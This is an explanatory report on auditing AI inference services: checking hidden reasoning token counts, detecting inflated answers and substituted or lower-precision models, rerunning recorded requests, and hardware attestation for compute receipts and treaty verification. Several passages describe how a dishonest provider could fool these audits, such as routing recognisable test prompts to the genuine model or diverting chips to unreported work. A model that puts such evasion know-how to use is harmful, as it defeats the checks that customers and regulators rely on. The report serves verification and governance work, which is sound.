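When a model writes private reasoning, the provider usually returns only the answer or a short summary, but charges for the reasoning too. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation that reasoning tokens are "billed as output tokens" and shows a single call that used 2,624 of them. If the example provider switched to a reasoning model that wrote 3,000 hidden tokens before each 300-token answer, the customer would see only 1,000 of the 4,000 tokens the model processed.

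Customers can't recount the hidden reasoning tokens because they can't see the text, and the provider has reason to withhold it, since competitors could use it to train their own models. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that hidden tokens often outnumber those in the visible answer by more than ten to one. It proposes a two-part method for auditing the count without revealing the text.

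The first part commits the provider to a number of tokens. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and turns each token and block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It hashes the embeddings, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which it gives to the auditor. When the auditor asks about a token, the provider must supply its embedding and the hashes along the path to the final one. For 2,624 tokens, each path has 12 hashes. This shows that the provider committed to that many entries, but it could have filled some of them with junk.

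The second part checks for junk, using two small neural networks to score whether sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. By default, the auditor starts by examining a tenth of the tokens in each of 30 per cent of the blocks, then checks more blocks if the scores look suspicious.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in medicine, code, mathematics and general subjects. The better version of the audit detected up to 94.7 per cent of cases on average when there were three times as many fabricated tokens as real ones, but the figure was 40.1 per cent when the provider forged only 10 per cent of the tokens. The audit also wrongly flags some honest providers, partly because real reasoning contains dead ends that have little to do with the final answer. The network that compares blocks with answers correctly passed 87.9 per cent of genuine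 samples. A provider that fails the whole audit is supposed to show the customer the original text, so some honest providers would have to reveal the text the method was meant to protect. The audit works only if the provider agrees to take part.

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three methods: *CoIn*, the statistical test above, and a method that predicts the length of the reasoning from the question and answer. They concluded that passing any of them does not prove that the token count is correct, because all three rely on evidence that the provider supplies. They want token counts tied to evidence outside the provider's control, such as hardware attestation, cryptographic proofs or a rerun by a third party. For example, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose cryptographic proofs for a small random sample of requests, which would also cover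 over-reported tokens.

### Accurate counts of inflated answers

A provider can also raise a customer's bill by making the model write longer answers. A check of the token count would find nothing wrong, because every token on the receipt is real and so is the computing behind it. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tests on four open models, hidden changes to a service could make answers at least ten times longer while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points, both on average.

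The audit needs only ordinary access to the service. For each of 20 questions, the auditor separately sends the original and a version designed to make the answer longer. Under normal service, the second answer is much longer than the first. If the provider is already stretching its answers, there is less room to lengthen them further, so the difference shrinks. The provider can't easily evade the audit by answering the modified questions normally, because that shrinks the difference further and strengthens the evidence against it.

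The tests varied the share of affected requests from none to all, and the average alarm rate across that range was 85.1 per cent. It rose to 94.4 per cent with 50 questions. False alarms averaged below 2 per cent but reached 7.3 per cent for one model when the provider used a harmless instruction to be helpful.

Chen and colleagues then audited 15 third-party services that sell access to GPT models, and seven triggered an alarm. They caution that this doesn't prove misconduct, since they could not see how the services were set up. Six of the seven only just reached the alarm threshold, which they had set using open models. None of the four services that sold the older GPT-4o mini triggered an alarm, while seven of the ten that sold versions of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 did. The newer models may simply respond differently to the longer question.

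A configuration hash could help, because an auditor who read the hashed list would see any instruction to write at length. Without one, customers can set a spending limit to cap their losses, but they still won't know the cause.

### What to record for each purpose

A billing receipt should give separate token counts for visible input, cached input, hidden reasoning and visible output, and the number of characters in the answer. Customers can then recount the visible text. Published experiments suggest that a dishonest provider could still add about 2 per cent to the output count under moderately strict sampling settings, and about 11 per cent under loose ones. The error in the hidden reasoning count has no useful limit unless the evidence comes from outside the provider.

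An auditor can learn little about which model a service runs from any of the four measures, because two different models can produce the same counts. Token totals for each configuration hash still show how much of the traffic each version handled, but they have the same errors as the counts used for billing.

A regulator who wants to know how much compute a model uses should make its own FLOP calculation from the separate token counts, the number of active parameters and, for long texts, the attention formula. If the provider also uses a draft model, the regulator should ask for the number of rejected tokens. In the example, leaving out rejected tokens caused an error of about 10 per cent, and counting cached tokens as new work caused an error of 150 per cent. These figures assume that the provider reports its tokens truthfully.

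Treaty inspectors need chip-seconds, because the cloud company can supply the total without relying on the AI provider's token counts. That total should be as accurate as the rental records, but it is hard to convert into an amount of work. At the H100's rated speed of about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, the FLOP in one request would take 0.034 seconds, a sixteenth of the average 0.55 chip-seconds. Some of that gap is normal, because chips spend much of their time moving data. Inspectors who compare recorded work with chip capacity therefore need to know how efficiently the AI provider normally runs its chips. Energy readings can help show whether the chips were busy or idle, but they are too coarse to assign to single requests.

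## Testing the model claim from outside and by running requests again

The compute estimate for a request is right only if the model named on the receipt produced the answer. A customer who doubts this can send the provider test prompts and study the replies. This doesn't require the provider's cooperation, but a provider that detects the test can defeat it. A checker who has the recorded text and the model's weights can get stronger evidence by running a past request again, which is called recomputation.

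### Asking the model, grading it and judging its style

Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put such questions to four open models, 500 times each. The models gave at most a family name and a developer, and they answered questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5 per cent of the time. A provider can also fake the name. When the researchers added a hidden instruction that began "You are LLaMA", the non-LLaMA models generally gave that name.

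Exam scores are also little help in detecting a provider that serves the right model at lower precision. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8 per cent.

Cai and colleagues then trained programs to tell from a text's style whether the original or the 8-bit copy had written it. The programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of program to tell unrelated models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. So a customer has a good chance of noticing a different model, but is unlikely to notice that the example provider switched Maverick from 16 bits to 8.

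### Comparing many answers with a reference copy

A model usually gives a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, so a single answer reveals little. Many answers to one prompt form a distribution, and an auditor can compare it with the distribution from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor sends 25 prompts about ten times each to both the provider and the trusted copy. The auditor then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, counts the positions at which they agree, and calculates

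D = (similarity within the provider's answers) + (similarity within the reference answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two)

If both sources run the same model, D is close to zero. To estimate how large D can get by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. If the real D is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled values, the auditor raises an alarm, which means an honest provider fails one audit in 20.

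In simulations, the test detected reduced precision and hidden watermarks with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. It almost always detected a completely different model, but only about three times in four when the substitute was a close relative, such as Llama 3.1 8B in place of Llama 3.1 70B. Gao and colleagues then used a stricter alarm threshold to audit 31 commercial services that sold four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the services gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and no audit cost more than a dollar.

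Cai and colleagues had less success with the same method. It flagged smaller models running at 8 bits less than 20 per cent of the time. It flagged larger 8-bit models more often, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the rate fell to about 5 per cent, the same as for an honest provider.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from much shorter answers. The auditor asks the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Even when told to choose at random, models pick some options more often than others, and the preferred options differ from model to model. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each, for a total of 250 requests. For each question, a chi-squared test compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted source. The auditor then combines the five results,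 giving most weight to the strongest evidence, so that one revealing question still counts when the other four are uninformative.

The researchers tried all 240 combinations of claimed and substituted models from a set of 16. For the four claimed models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5 per cent of the time. Auditing one of these four cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. Every combination involved two different models, so the results don't show whether the test would detect a change in the precision of a single model.

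The test also raises alarms when the right model answers under different settings. For DeepSeek's Flash model, moderate changes such as an instruction to answer in lower case or in a fixed data format made the service fail the test at least 99 per cent of the time. An alarm therefore shows that the service behaves differently from the reference, but not necessarily that it uses a different model.

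### What audits of unofficial resellers found

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. The study found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and audited three of them. Of the 24 model offerings it tested, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's replies to selected questions with a database of known models. In one case, replies sold as GPT-4o-mini most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

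To measure the error rates, the researchers set up six services, three honest and three that substituted another model. The fingerprint check wrongly flagged the honest ones 3 per cent of the time and missed the substitutes 5 per cent of the time. The corresponding rates for Gao and colleagues' test were 4.7 and 18.7 per cent. If these rates carry over to the real resellers, false alarms would explain only about one of the 11 failures. But at least one failure doesn't look like a way to save money, because the reseller's GPT-5-mini most resembled the larger GPT-5.

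Passing the fingerprint check can also mislead a customer who relies on it alone. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model in the check, but they answered about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while Google's own service scored 83.8 per cent. The researchers could not establish the cause.

### Why a provider can defeat these tests

All these tests assume that the provider treats test prompts like any others. A provider that recognises them can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The 250 requests in an audit are 0.0025 per cent of the example provider's daily traffic, so answering them with the genuine model costs it almost nothing. Test prompts aren't hard to recognise, since few real customers ask a model to pick a colour 50 times. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could also compare incoming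 prompts with known exam questions.

An auditor can make the test harder to spot by using ordinary prompts and sending them from several accounts. Gao and colleagues' test works with any prompts, but it needs about ten answers to each, and a provider could notice the repetition. Miao and colleagues leave the problem of providers recognising audits to future work. Until someone solves it, an outside test can show that a careless provider is cheating, but passing the test doesn't show that a provider is honest, because it may have recognised the audit.

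### Closed models have no independent reference

The auditor also needs a trusted copy to compare against. Anyone with enough chips can run Maverick, but only the developer of a closed model such as Claude, or a company it has allowed to host the model, can run that model. Miao and colleagues used the developers' own services as the reference for closed models. This is reasonable when the auditor suspects a reseller, but an auditor who suspects the developer would be comparing the service with itself.

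An auditor can still save answers from a developer's service in March and compare them with its answers in June. A difference shows that something changed, but not whether the March answers came from the model the developer had advertised.

Some providers return the probability of each token, which Cai and colleagues found to be much stronger evidence than text. Anthropic's service did not provide these probabilities as of March 2025, and a checker must run the model to interpret them.

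### How to rerun a recorded request

Recomputation removes the problem of recognisable tests because the checker picks from requests the provider has already answered. For one receipt from the example provider, the checker would take these steps:

1. Obtain the stored request and answer, hash them, and compare the results with the hashes on the receipt. The request must include everything the model read, such as the system prompt.
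2. Load the model, confirm that its files match the weight hash, and apply the precision and other settings in the configuration list.
3. Feed the request and the recorded answer to the model together, in a single pass. At each of the 300 answer positions, the model calculates a score for every token that could come next.
4. Compare these scores with the token the provider returned, or compare the model's internal values with a short record of them that the provider saved at the time.
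5. Accept or reject the receipt according to a rule fixed in advance.

The third step makes checking faster than answering, because the model only has to read the answer, not write it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that servers often process text three to five times as fast when reading as when writing. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a project that trained a model on computers whose owners it didn't have to trust, says that checking an answer can be up to 100 times as fast as generating it.

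### Why the same input can give different answers

Computers don't do exact arithmetic, so the checker's scores rarely match the provider's exactly, and the checker can't reject every difference. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of two open models, always choosing the most likely token. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies.

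The main cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and the same happens with the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but a model adds up billions of products, and the order of addition depends on the type of chip and the software.

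The order can also depend on how many requests the server is handling at once. Each server in the example handles about 87 on average, and the number varies from moment to moment. The software may split up the sums differently for 80 requests than for 90, so another customer's traffic can change the last digits of a calculation.

Models such as Maverick, which use only a few groups of weights (experts) for each token, have another source of variation. In some of them, each expert can process only a limited number of tokens at a time, so which expert processes a token can depend on the other requests on the server.

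These differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two have almost equal scores. Every later token then follows from a different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who gave Qwen-3-235B the same input 1,000 times, always took the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

A checker can deal with this by accepting small differences, or the provider can set up its computers so that no differences arise.

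### Accepting small differences

*TOPLOC* describes a way to compare internal values. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer, which rounding affects least, and packs them into a 258-byte record. The checker recomputes the numbers and accepts the record if few enough differ in size and the remaining digits are close enough. In tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, this method caught every change of model, prompt or precision, without a false alarm. In the running example, the records would take up about 2.8 kilobytes per request, or 28 gigabytes a day for all traffic, roughly nine times as much as the receipts.

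Karvonen and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that the method's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as reduced precision. A checker should set a separate threshold for each model, using runs known to be genuine. The second, more serious objection is that a provider could write the answer with a cheap model, run the genuine model over the finished text once, and save the internal values from that run. The record would pass perfectly, and the provider would still save money because processing a finished text costs less than generating one.

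Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by checking how the provider chose each token. Many servers choose tokens by adding random noise to the scores:

total = score + temperature × noise

The token with the highest total of score and noise is chosen. The noise comes from the seed, so a checker who knows the seed can reproduce it exactly. Suppose that at temperature 1 the scores for "cat" and "dog" are 5.0 and 4.6, and the noise values are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the answer should contain "dog". The provider's error at this position is zero if the answer contains "dog" and 0.3 if it contains "cat". Rounding occasionally causes small errors when totals are nearly tied, but a different model causes larger errors more often. The checker averages the errors over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

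In the researchers' tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. They could distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original within 300 tokens, the length of one answer in the example, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For Llama 3.1 8B, they could also detect subtler changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, within a few thousand tokens. The temperature change was harder to detect in a mixture-of-experts model, like Maverick, when the honest runs came from two types of chip, because more variation among honest providers makes dishonest ones harder to identify.

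The provider does no extra computing and stores no extra data if the receipt includes the seed and temperature, as the sample receipt does. The customer should choose the seed. Otherwise, a provider that gave a false one-word answer could try seeds until it found one that makes the genuine model give the same answer.

Customers of open models can already use a version of this method without a receipt. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the sampling noise, and replay the provider's answers on their own copy of the model. The checker scores each token given the provider's earlier tokens, so an early mismatch doesn't cause later ones. Cai and colleagues' failure to get exact matches therefore doesn't rule out this method.

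Recomputation can also expose honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in their answers.

### Making the computation repeatable

The alternative is to fix everything that could change the result. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that fixes the chip type, driver, software and seed, and uses custom routines that always add numbers in the same order. The checker then only has to compare the two answers byte for byte.

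The company ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines, 10,000 runs in total, and every result matched. The fixed order made answers about 1.8 per cent slower. When the company compared an H100 with the older A100, none of the results matched, so the checker needs the same type of chip as the provider. These are the company's own figures. It also tested speed with batches of only eight requests, and its main test of changing batch sizes varied them by 20 per cent. The example provider has about 87 requests on each server, and presumably far fewer at night, so it could not assume that its own slowdown would be 1.8 per cent.

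In the EigenAI design, the provider puts down a deposit and posts each encrypted request and answer with a signed receipt. Anyone can challenge a receipt for a limited time. A group of other operators then decrypts the request inside isolated hardware, runs it again and votes. If fewer than two-thirds find that the answer matches, the provider loses its deposit.

| Method | What the provider must do | Reported result | Main weakness |
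|---|---|---|---|
| *TOPLOC* | Save 258 bytes per 32 tokens | No errors on three models | Can't show how the provider chose the tokens |
| Token-DiFR | Record the seed and settings | Near-perfect detection of 4-bit copies in 300 tokens | Less sensitive when honest chips vary |
| EigenAI | Fix chips, software and order of addition | 10,000 of 10,000 runs matched | Needs identical chips |

### How many requests to check

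No one needs to rerun all 10 million requests a day, because a random sample can put a limit on the share of bad ones. Let f be the share of receipts that name the wrong model. A randomly chosen receipt passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)^n. The checker wants the largest f that could still produce a clean sample 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

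If all n checks pass, the checker can say with 95 per cent confidence that the share of bad requests is below about 3/n.

| Checks, all passed | Bad share is below | Possible bad answers among 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the log. A provider with 10 billion requests a day would need the same 3,000 checks for the same percentage. At the example provider's average of 0.55 chip-seconds per request, 3,000 checks would take one eight-chip server less than four minutes.

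Rare cheating is harder to find. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 affected an estimated 0.03 per cent of traffic. A sample of 3,000 requests would have only a 59 per cent chance of including an affected one, and the checker would need about 10,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance.

The formula assumes that every bad answer fails its check and every honest one passes. If the check catches only half of the bad answers, the limit doubles to 0.2 per cent. False alarms are a bigger practical problem. At a rate of 1 per cent, about 30 of 3,000 honest answers would fail, and the checker could almost never report a clean sample. Byte-for-byte comparison avoids this. With tolerance methods, the checker should combine many answers before reaching a verdict. This makes widespread cheating easier to detect but can hide a few bad answers among many good ones.

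The result also depends on the sample being random and on the provider being unable to predict or influence it. The provider should therefore publish a hash of the day's complete log before anyone draws the sample, and a missing text should count as a failed check. In the INTELLECT-2 project, the computer owners didn't know which answers the checkers would pick, so they had a reason to produce every answer honestly.

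The other condition is that the log must omit nothing, since a sample can't include requests that left no receipt.

When a provider cheats for money, penalties can reduce the number of checks needed. Alves and colleagues calculate the expected gain from a false answer as (1 − p)G − pS, where p is the chance of getting caught, G is the gain and S is the penalty. Suppose a cheap substitute saves a tenth of a cent and a failed check costs $1,000. Cheating then loses money on average if the checker examines more than one answer in a million, or about ten a day in the example. But a fine would hardly deter a government that is hiding a training run.

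### Who can rerun a request

A checker needs both the model's weights and the text of the requests and answers. Customers of the example provider can download Maverick and check their own requests if they have a server large enough to hold it. An auditor who wants to sample from all the traffic also needs other customers' questions and answers, which may include medical details or trade secrets. If the model is closed, the auditor needs weights that the developer guards as its most valuable property. Few companies would give an outsider both the weights and the text, and a government would be even less likely to give them to a foreign inspector.

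EigenAI is designed to avoid this by decrypting the text only inside the isolated hardware of the operators who rerun the requests. Alves and colleagues also state that the original provider never sees the text, but they describe the provider running the model on the request and encrypting the result. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the provider uses isolated hardware too. Every checker must also be able to load the model, so the design suits open weights better than secret ones. A provider that won't share its weights could instead produce cryptographic proofs for the sampled requests, but this takes much more computation per request.

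## Hardware that signs what it ran

Rerunning a request requires a checker who is allowed to see both the model's weights and the user's text. With a trusted execution environment, the provider doesn't have to hand over either, because the computer that answers the request also produces the evidence. This environment is a part of the computer that the hardware seals off from everyone with access to the machine, including its owner. Software inside it can read the data, but the operating system and administrators see only an encrypted version.

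The sealed part is now often a whole virtual machine. A cloud provider normally runs several virtual machines on one server under a control program, the hypervisor, which can read the memory of all of them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives. Large models run on separate AI chips with their own memory, so the seal has to cover those chips too. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode for this purpose. On a server with eight of the newer Blackwell chips, the mode also encrypts the traffic between chips (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

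Sealing keeps data secret, but a checker also needs to know what software is running in the sealed environment. The hardware provides this information through attestation, a signed statement about the software it loaded.

### From start-up to signed receipt

Suppose the example provider seals each of its eight servers. When a server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, from the firmware to the operating system to the program that serves the model. It combines the hashes in a protected register:

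new value = H(old value, hash of the next piece)

The final value, called the measurement, depends on every piece and their order. Maverick's weights are usually not part of this start-up software, but the serving program can hash the weight files as it loads them and reject any that don't match.

The chip then signs a report that contains the measurement. The chip's maker has built a secret key into it, and that key certifies a second key, which signs the reports. The maker's certificates let a checker confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. The checker also sends a nonce (a number used only once), which the chip includes in the report so that the provider can't reuse an old report. The AI chips produce their own reports.

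Next, the checker compares the measurement with an approved value. If they match, a separate computer called a keyserver can release the decryption keys. The developer of a closed model can encrypt its weights so that a server with altered software, which won't receive the keys, cannot read them. Maverick's weights are public, but its users can protect their requests in a similar way. The report includes a public key, which a user's device uses to encrypt the request so that only the sealed software can read it.

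The sealed software also creates a key pair for signing receipts and has the chip include the public key in the report. After each answer, the software counts the tokens, fills in the other fields and signs the receipt. A checker can trace a receipt's signature to the key in the report, and from there to the chip and its maker. The server needs only one report each time it starts, so 116 receipts a second require 116 ordinary signatures and no new reports.

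Attestation makes several receipt fields more reliable because it identifies the signing software, which an auditor can then review. Tsyrulnikov's format works this way, though a checker still has to trust that software for most of its fields. If the reviewed program counts hidden reasoning tokens correctly, the customer can rely on the count without seeing the reasoning. The auditor can also see whether the program rounds the weights to 8 bits, which would not change the hash of the 16-bit files.

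The measurement has to cover everything that affects the answer. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post by a Machine Intelligence Research Institute fellow, suggests that gaps in coverage may be the most likely way for these systems to fail. It cites a Trail of Bits security audit of WhatsApp's private AI design, which found that feature switches and start-up options can matter as much as the program itself. If Anthropic had run Claude Fable 5 in a sealed environment and loaded its hidden steering vectors from an unmeasured file, attestation would not have revealed them.

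The measurement describes the software only at start-up. An attacker who later takes control of the operating system inside the sealed part could change the serving program without changing the measurement. Designers reduce this risk by leaving out remote access, package installers and anything else that can alter a running system.

### Evidence and verdict

A measurement is a string of 32 or 48 bytes, which means nothing to a customer who doesn't know which values are acceptable. Under the internet standard RFC 9334, an attester produces the evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party acts on the verdict. In the example, these are the provider's server, an appraisal service and the customer. The AI company Cohere sells a sealed service that divides the work this way. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, an Intel service appraises the hardware's evidence, and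 customers can check the result before they send any data.

The value of the verdict depends on who chose the approved measurements. If the example provider writes the software, approves the measurement and runs the verifier, a positive verdict shows only that the server runs what the provider intended. An auditor who wants more has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the approved program. Rebuilding the program and comparing hashes can confirm this, but many build processes introduce small differences that keep the hashes from matching.

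A verdict can also become outdated. If researchers find a serious flaw in a firmware version in June, a checker should no longer trust servers that still run it, even though they passed in March. The provider should therefore keep the original signed reports alongside the verdicts, so that an auditor who knows about the flaw can reassess the March receipts.

### Systems already in use

Since 2024, Apple has run a sealed AI service called Private Cloud Compute for requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose measurement matches a release in a public transparency log. Apple promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days or when an update is available, whichever comes first. Outside researchers can then inspect the program that handled the requests. Apple also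 offers them testing tools, some of the source code and rewards for finding flaws, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

The original system used only Apple's own chips. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's data centres, with Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and a Google security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple also said the new servers would gradually gain the full set of protections during a summer preview.

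Google announced its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how the service uses AMD's sealed environments for ordinary processors and a hardened platform for Google's own AI chips. A server gets its credentials only after its attestation matches Google's internal reference values. Google publishes hashes of the programs and has had an outside firm review the design. At launch, outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence, though Google planned to let them.

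In Google's design, the user's device checks the front-end server, which checks the servers behind it. The device therefore has no direct evidence about the machine that runs the model and must rely on the front end to have checked it. A compute receipt from such a system would need to include the model server's report or be signed by that server.

Both companies built these services for privacy, which restricts what they could record. Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging and can release only the types of log entries and metrics that the company has specified and audited in advance. A token count could be one of these. Adding the customer's account, as Dean and Larsen want, would be harder, because both systems separate a user's identity from the request.

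Anthropic has published a design, developed with the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), but said it was too early to predict what features might follow. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes keeping most of the inference server outside the sealed part, so engineers can change it freely. A small program inside the sealed part decrypts the data, passes it to the AI chips and accepts only signed, reviewed code. An auditor therefore has less to examine. But another server turns the user's text into tokens, so a receipt signed by the small program couldn't show on its own that the tokens came from the user's request.

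Anthropic writes that the decision to trust an environment "ultimately rests on the keyserver". It is exploring versions that let other parties check the code and run their own keyservers. An auditor running its own keyserver could withhold keys from any server whose software it had not approved.

### TRACE

In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced that it would take over TRACE, a format for hardware-backed records of what AI agents do. The company OPAQUE developed the format with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the foundation.

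The PyPI download page for *TRACE v0.1* shows a sample record. It contains the model's name, a hash of its weights, the hardware's measurement, hashes of the agent's policy and tool calls, and an entry in a public log. A separate "appraisal" field contains the verdict and the verifier's address, so readers can see who made the judgement. The sample doesn't include the chip's full signed report, so anyone who doubts the verifier would have to get it elsewhere.

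The sample also lacks token counts, running time and separate hashes of the request and the answer. A metering scheme would have to add them. TRACE could still save the scheme's designers work, because it already has fields for the model, the evidence and the verdict.

The weight hash is also easy to misunderstand. The sample combines a measurement from an AMD processor with the hash of a Claude model's weights. But an agent usually reaches a closed model like Claude over the internet, in which case the AMD processor measures the agent's software, not Claude's weights, and someone else would have supplied the hash. Similarly, a routing service that runs in a sealed environment can prove which provider it chose, but not which model that provider ran.

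TRACE is still a developer preview, and its format may change before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but downloads can be automated and don't show how many companies issue records. It is also unclear which organization hosts the technical work. The foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later reported that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

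### The cost in speed

Sealing an AI server slows it down, but estimates vary widely. For the H100, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found almost no slowdown with a 70-billion-parameter model and more with smaller ones. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured 4 to 8 per cent fewer tokens processed per second. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent for two models, but these are percentages of the lower, sealed speed. Relative to the normal speed, the losses are about 15 and 17.5 per cent. The same paper found that the first token took 22 to 28 per cent longer to arrive.

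Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity for similar single-chip services. If the same range applied to the example provider, the provider would need 10 to 16 more H100s, or two more servers.

Asad and Grunseid measured a loss on Blackwell of about 1.5 per cent with four chips and 3 per cent with eight, using a model with 229 billion parameters. They also found losses of 30 to 40 per cent with standard software and with some workloads that had long inputs and short outputs. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so an independent test would be useful.

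Their experiments explain much of this range. The processor sends the AI chip a stream of commands, and sealing adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In a test program that needed 181 commands per step, sealing made each step 2.4 times as long. When the researchers bundled the commands into one, sealing made the step only 4 per cent longer. Encrypting traffic between chips adds a delay that bundling can't remove, and it matters most while the model reads its input. The example requests have more input than output, so the provider might lose more than 3 per cent even with well-tuned software.

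Attestation itself adds little to inference time. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested an attestation system on Nvidia's H200 and found no slowdown beyond that caused by the sealed environment.

Sealing also makes compute harder to measure. Nvidia's confidential mode disables detailed profiling of the chip and restricts its timers, because an attacker could use such measurements to infer secrets. The sealed software can still count tokens and record how long an answer took. But an auditor could check those figures against the chip's own record of its activity only outside confidential mode, and would otherwise need external sensors.

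### Weak points and replies

**Trust in the chip maker.** A company that can issue valid chip keys can produce a report for any software, even without a chip. Gloria Z considers this the hardest assumption to accept. Using more than one maker reduces the risk. For parts that could leak user data, Apple's service on Google Cloud requires evidence from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest maker could not forge all of it. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan also let outsiders inspect security-critical parts, though they can't easily confirm that a factory followed the design. On its own hardware, Apple makes the chip, writes the software and runs the service. It hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine its statement about its controls over setting up these servers, and published the result in Apple (2025), which covers the year to July 2025. This gives outsiders some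 assurance, but they still have to trust Apple's records and the auditor.

**Physical attacks.** Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to extract its secret keys, and noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia's H100 documentation excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from what the chip's confidential mode protects against. The damage could extend beyond that machine, because anyone with a stolen key could sign false reports about software that never ran. A checker could limit this by capping the receipts it accepts from each chip at the number that chip could produce in a day. Apple photographs server components at high resolution before sealing each machine, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer watch the checks when the machine reaches the data centre. The example provider rents its chips and has no physical access to them, so it would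 need the cloud provider's cooperation to attack them this way.

**Large models.** The example is hard to build on rented H100s because Google Cloud's confidential option, which Wang and colleagues used, provides a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, and an 8-bit copy of Maverick needs 400 gigabytes. Blackwell removes this obstacle for models of Maverick's size. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on one sealed server with eight chips. Larger models may need several servers, which must attest to one another and encrypt the traffic between them. Google says its service does this. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead across servers, which they expect to be harder to keep low.

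A commercial provider trying to save money probably wouldn't break into a chip, but a government hiding a training run might. That government could have the machines in its own buildings and influence over the companies that make the chips, so an inspector from a rival country would have little reason to accept a report signed with a key from one of those companies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) has the service provider guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware's root key, but a hostile state's guarantee would give an inspector little assurance. Gloria Z thinks both sides would need hardware they could audit, and some treaty designs don't require chips that both sides trust.

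### Work that attestation does not cover

Even if every sealed server reports accurately, the reports cover only those servers. The provider could rent another server and answer requests on it without issuing receipts. It could also start a second virtual machine on a server that already reports. Sealed virtual machines can't inspect one another, so the first would keep producing accurate reports while the second ran another model.

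The hidden share could be small and still matter. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the operator diverts 1 per cent of them, the hidden chips can do

100 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations a second

At full speed, they would take about 116 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in the treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The example provider's 64 chips would take about six months, and the provider would have to stop serving customers.

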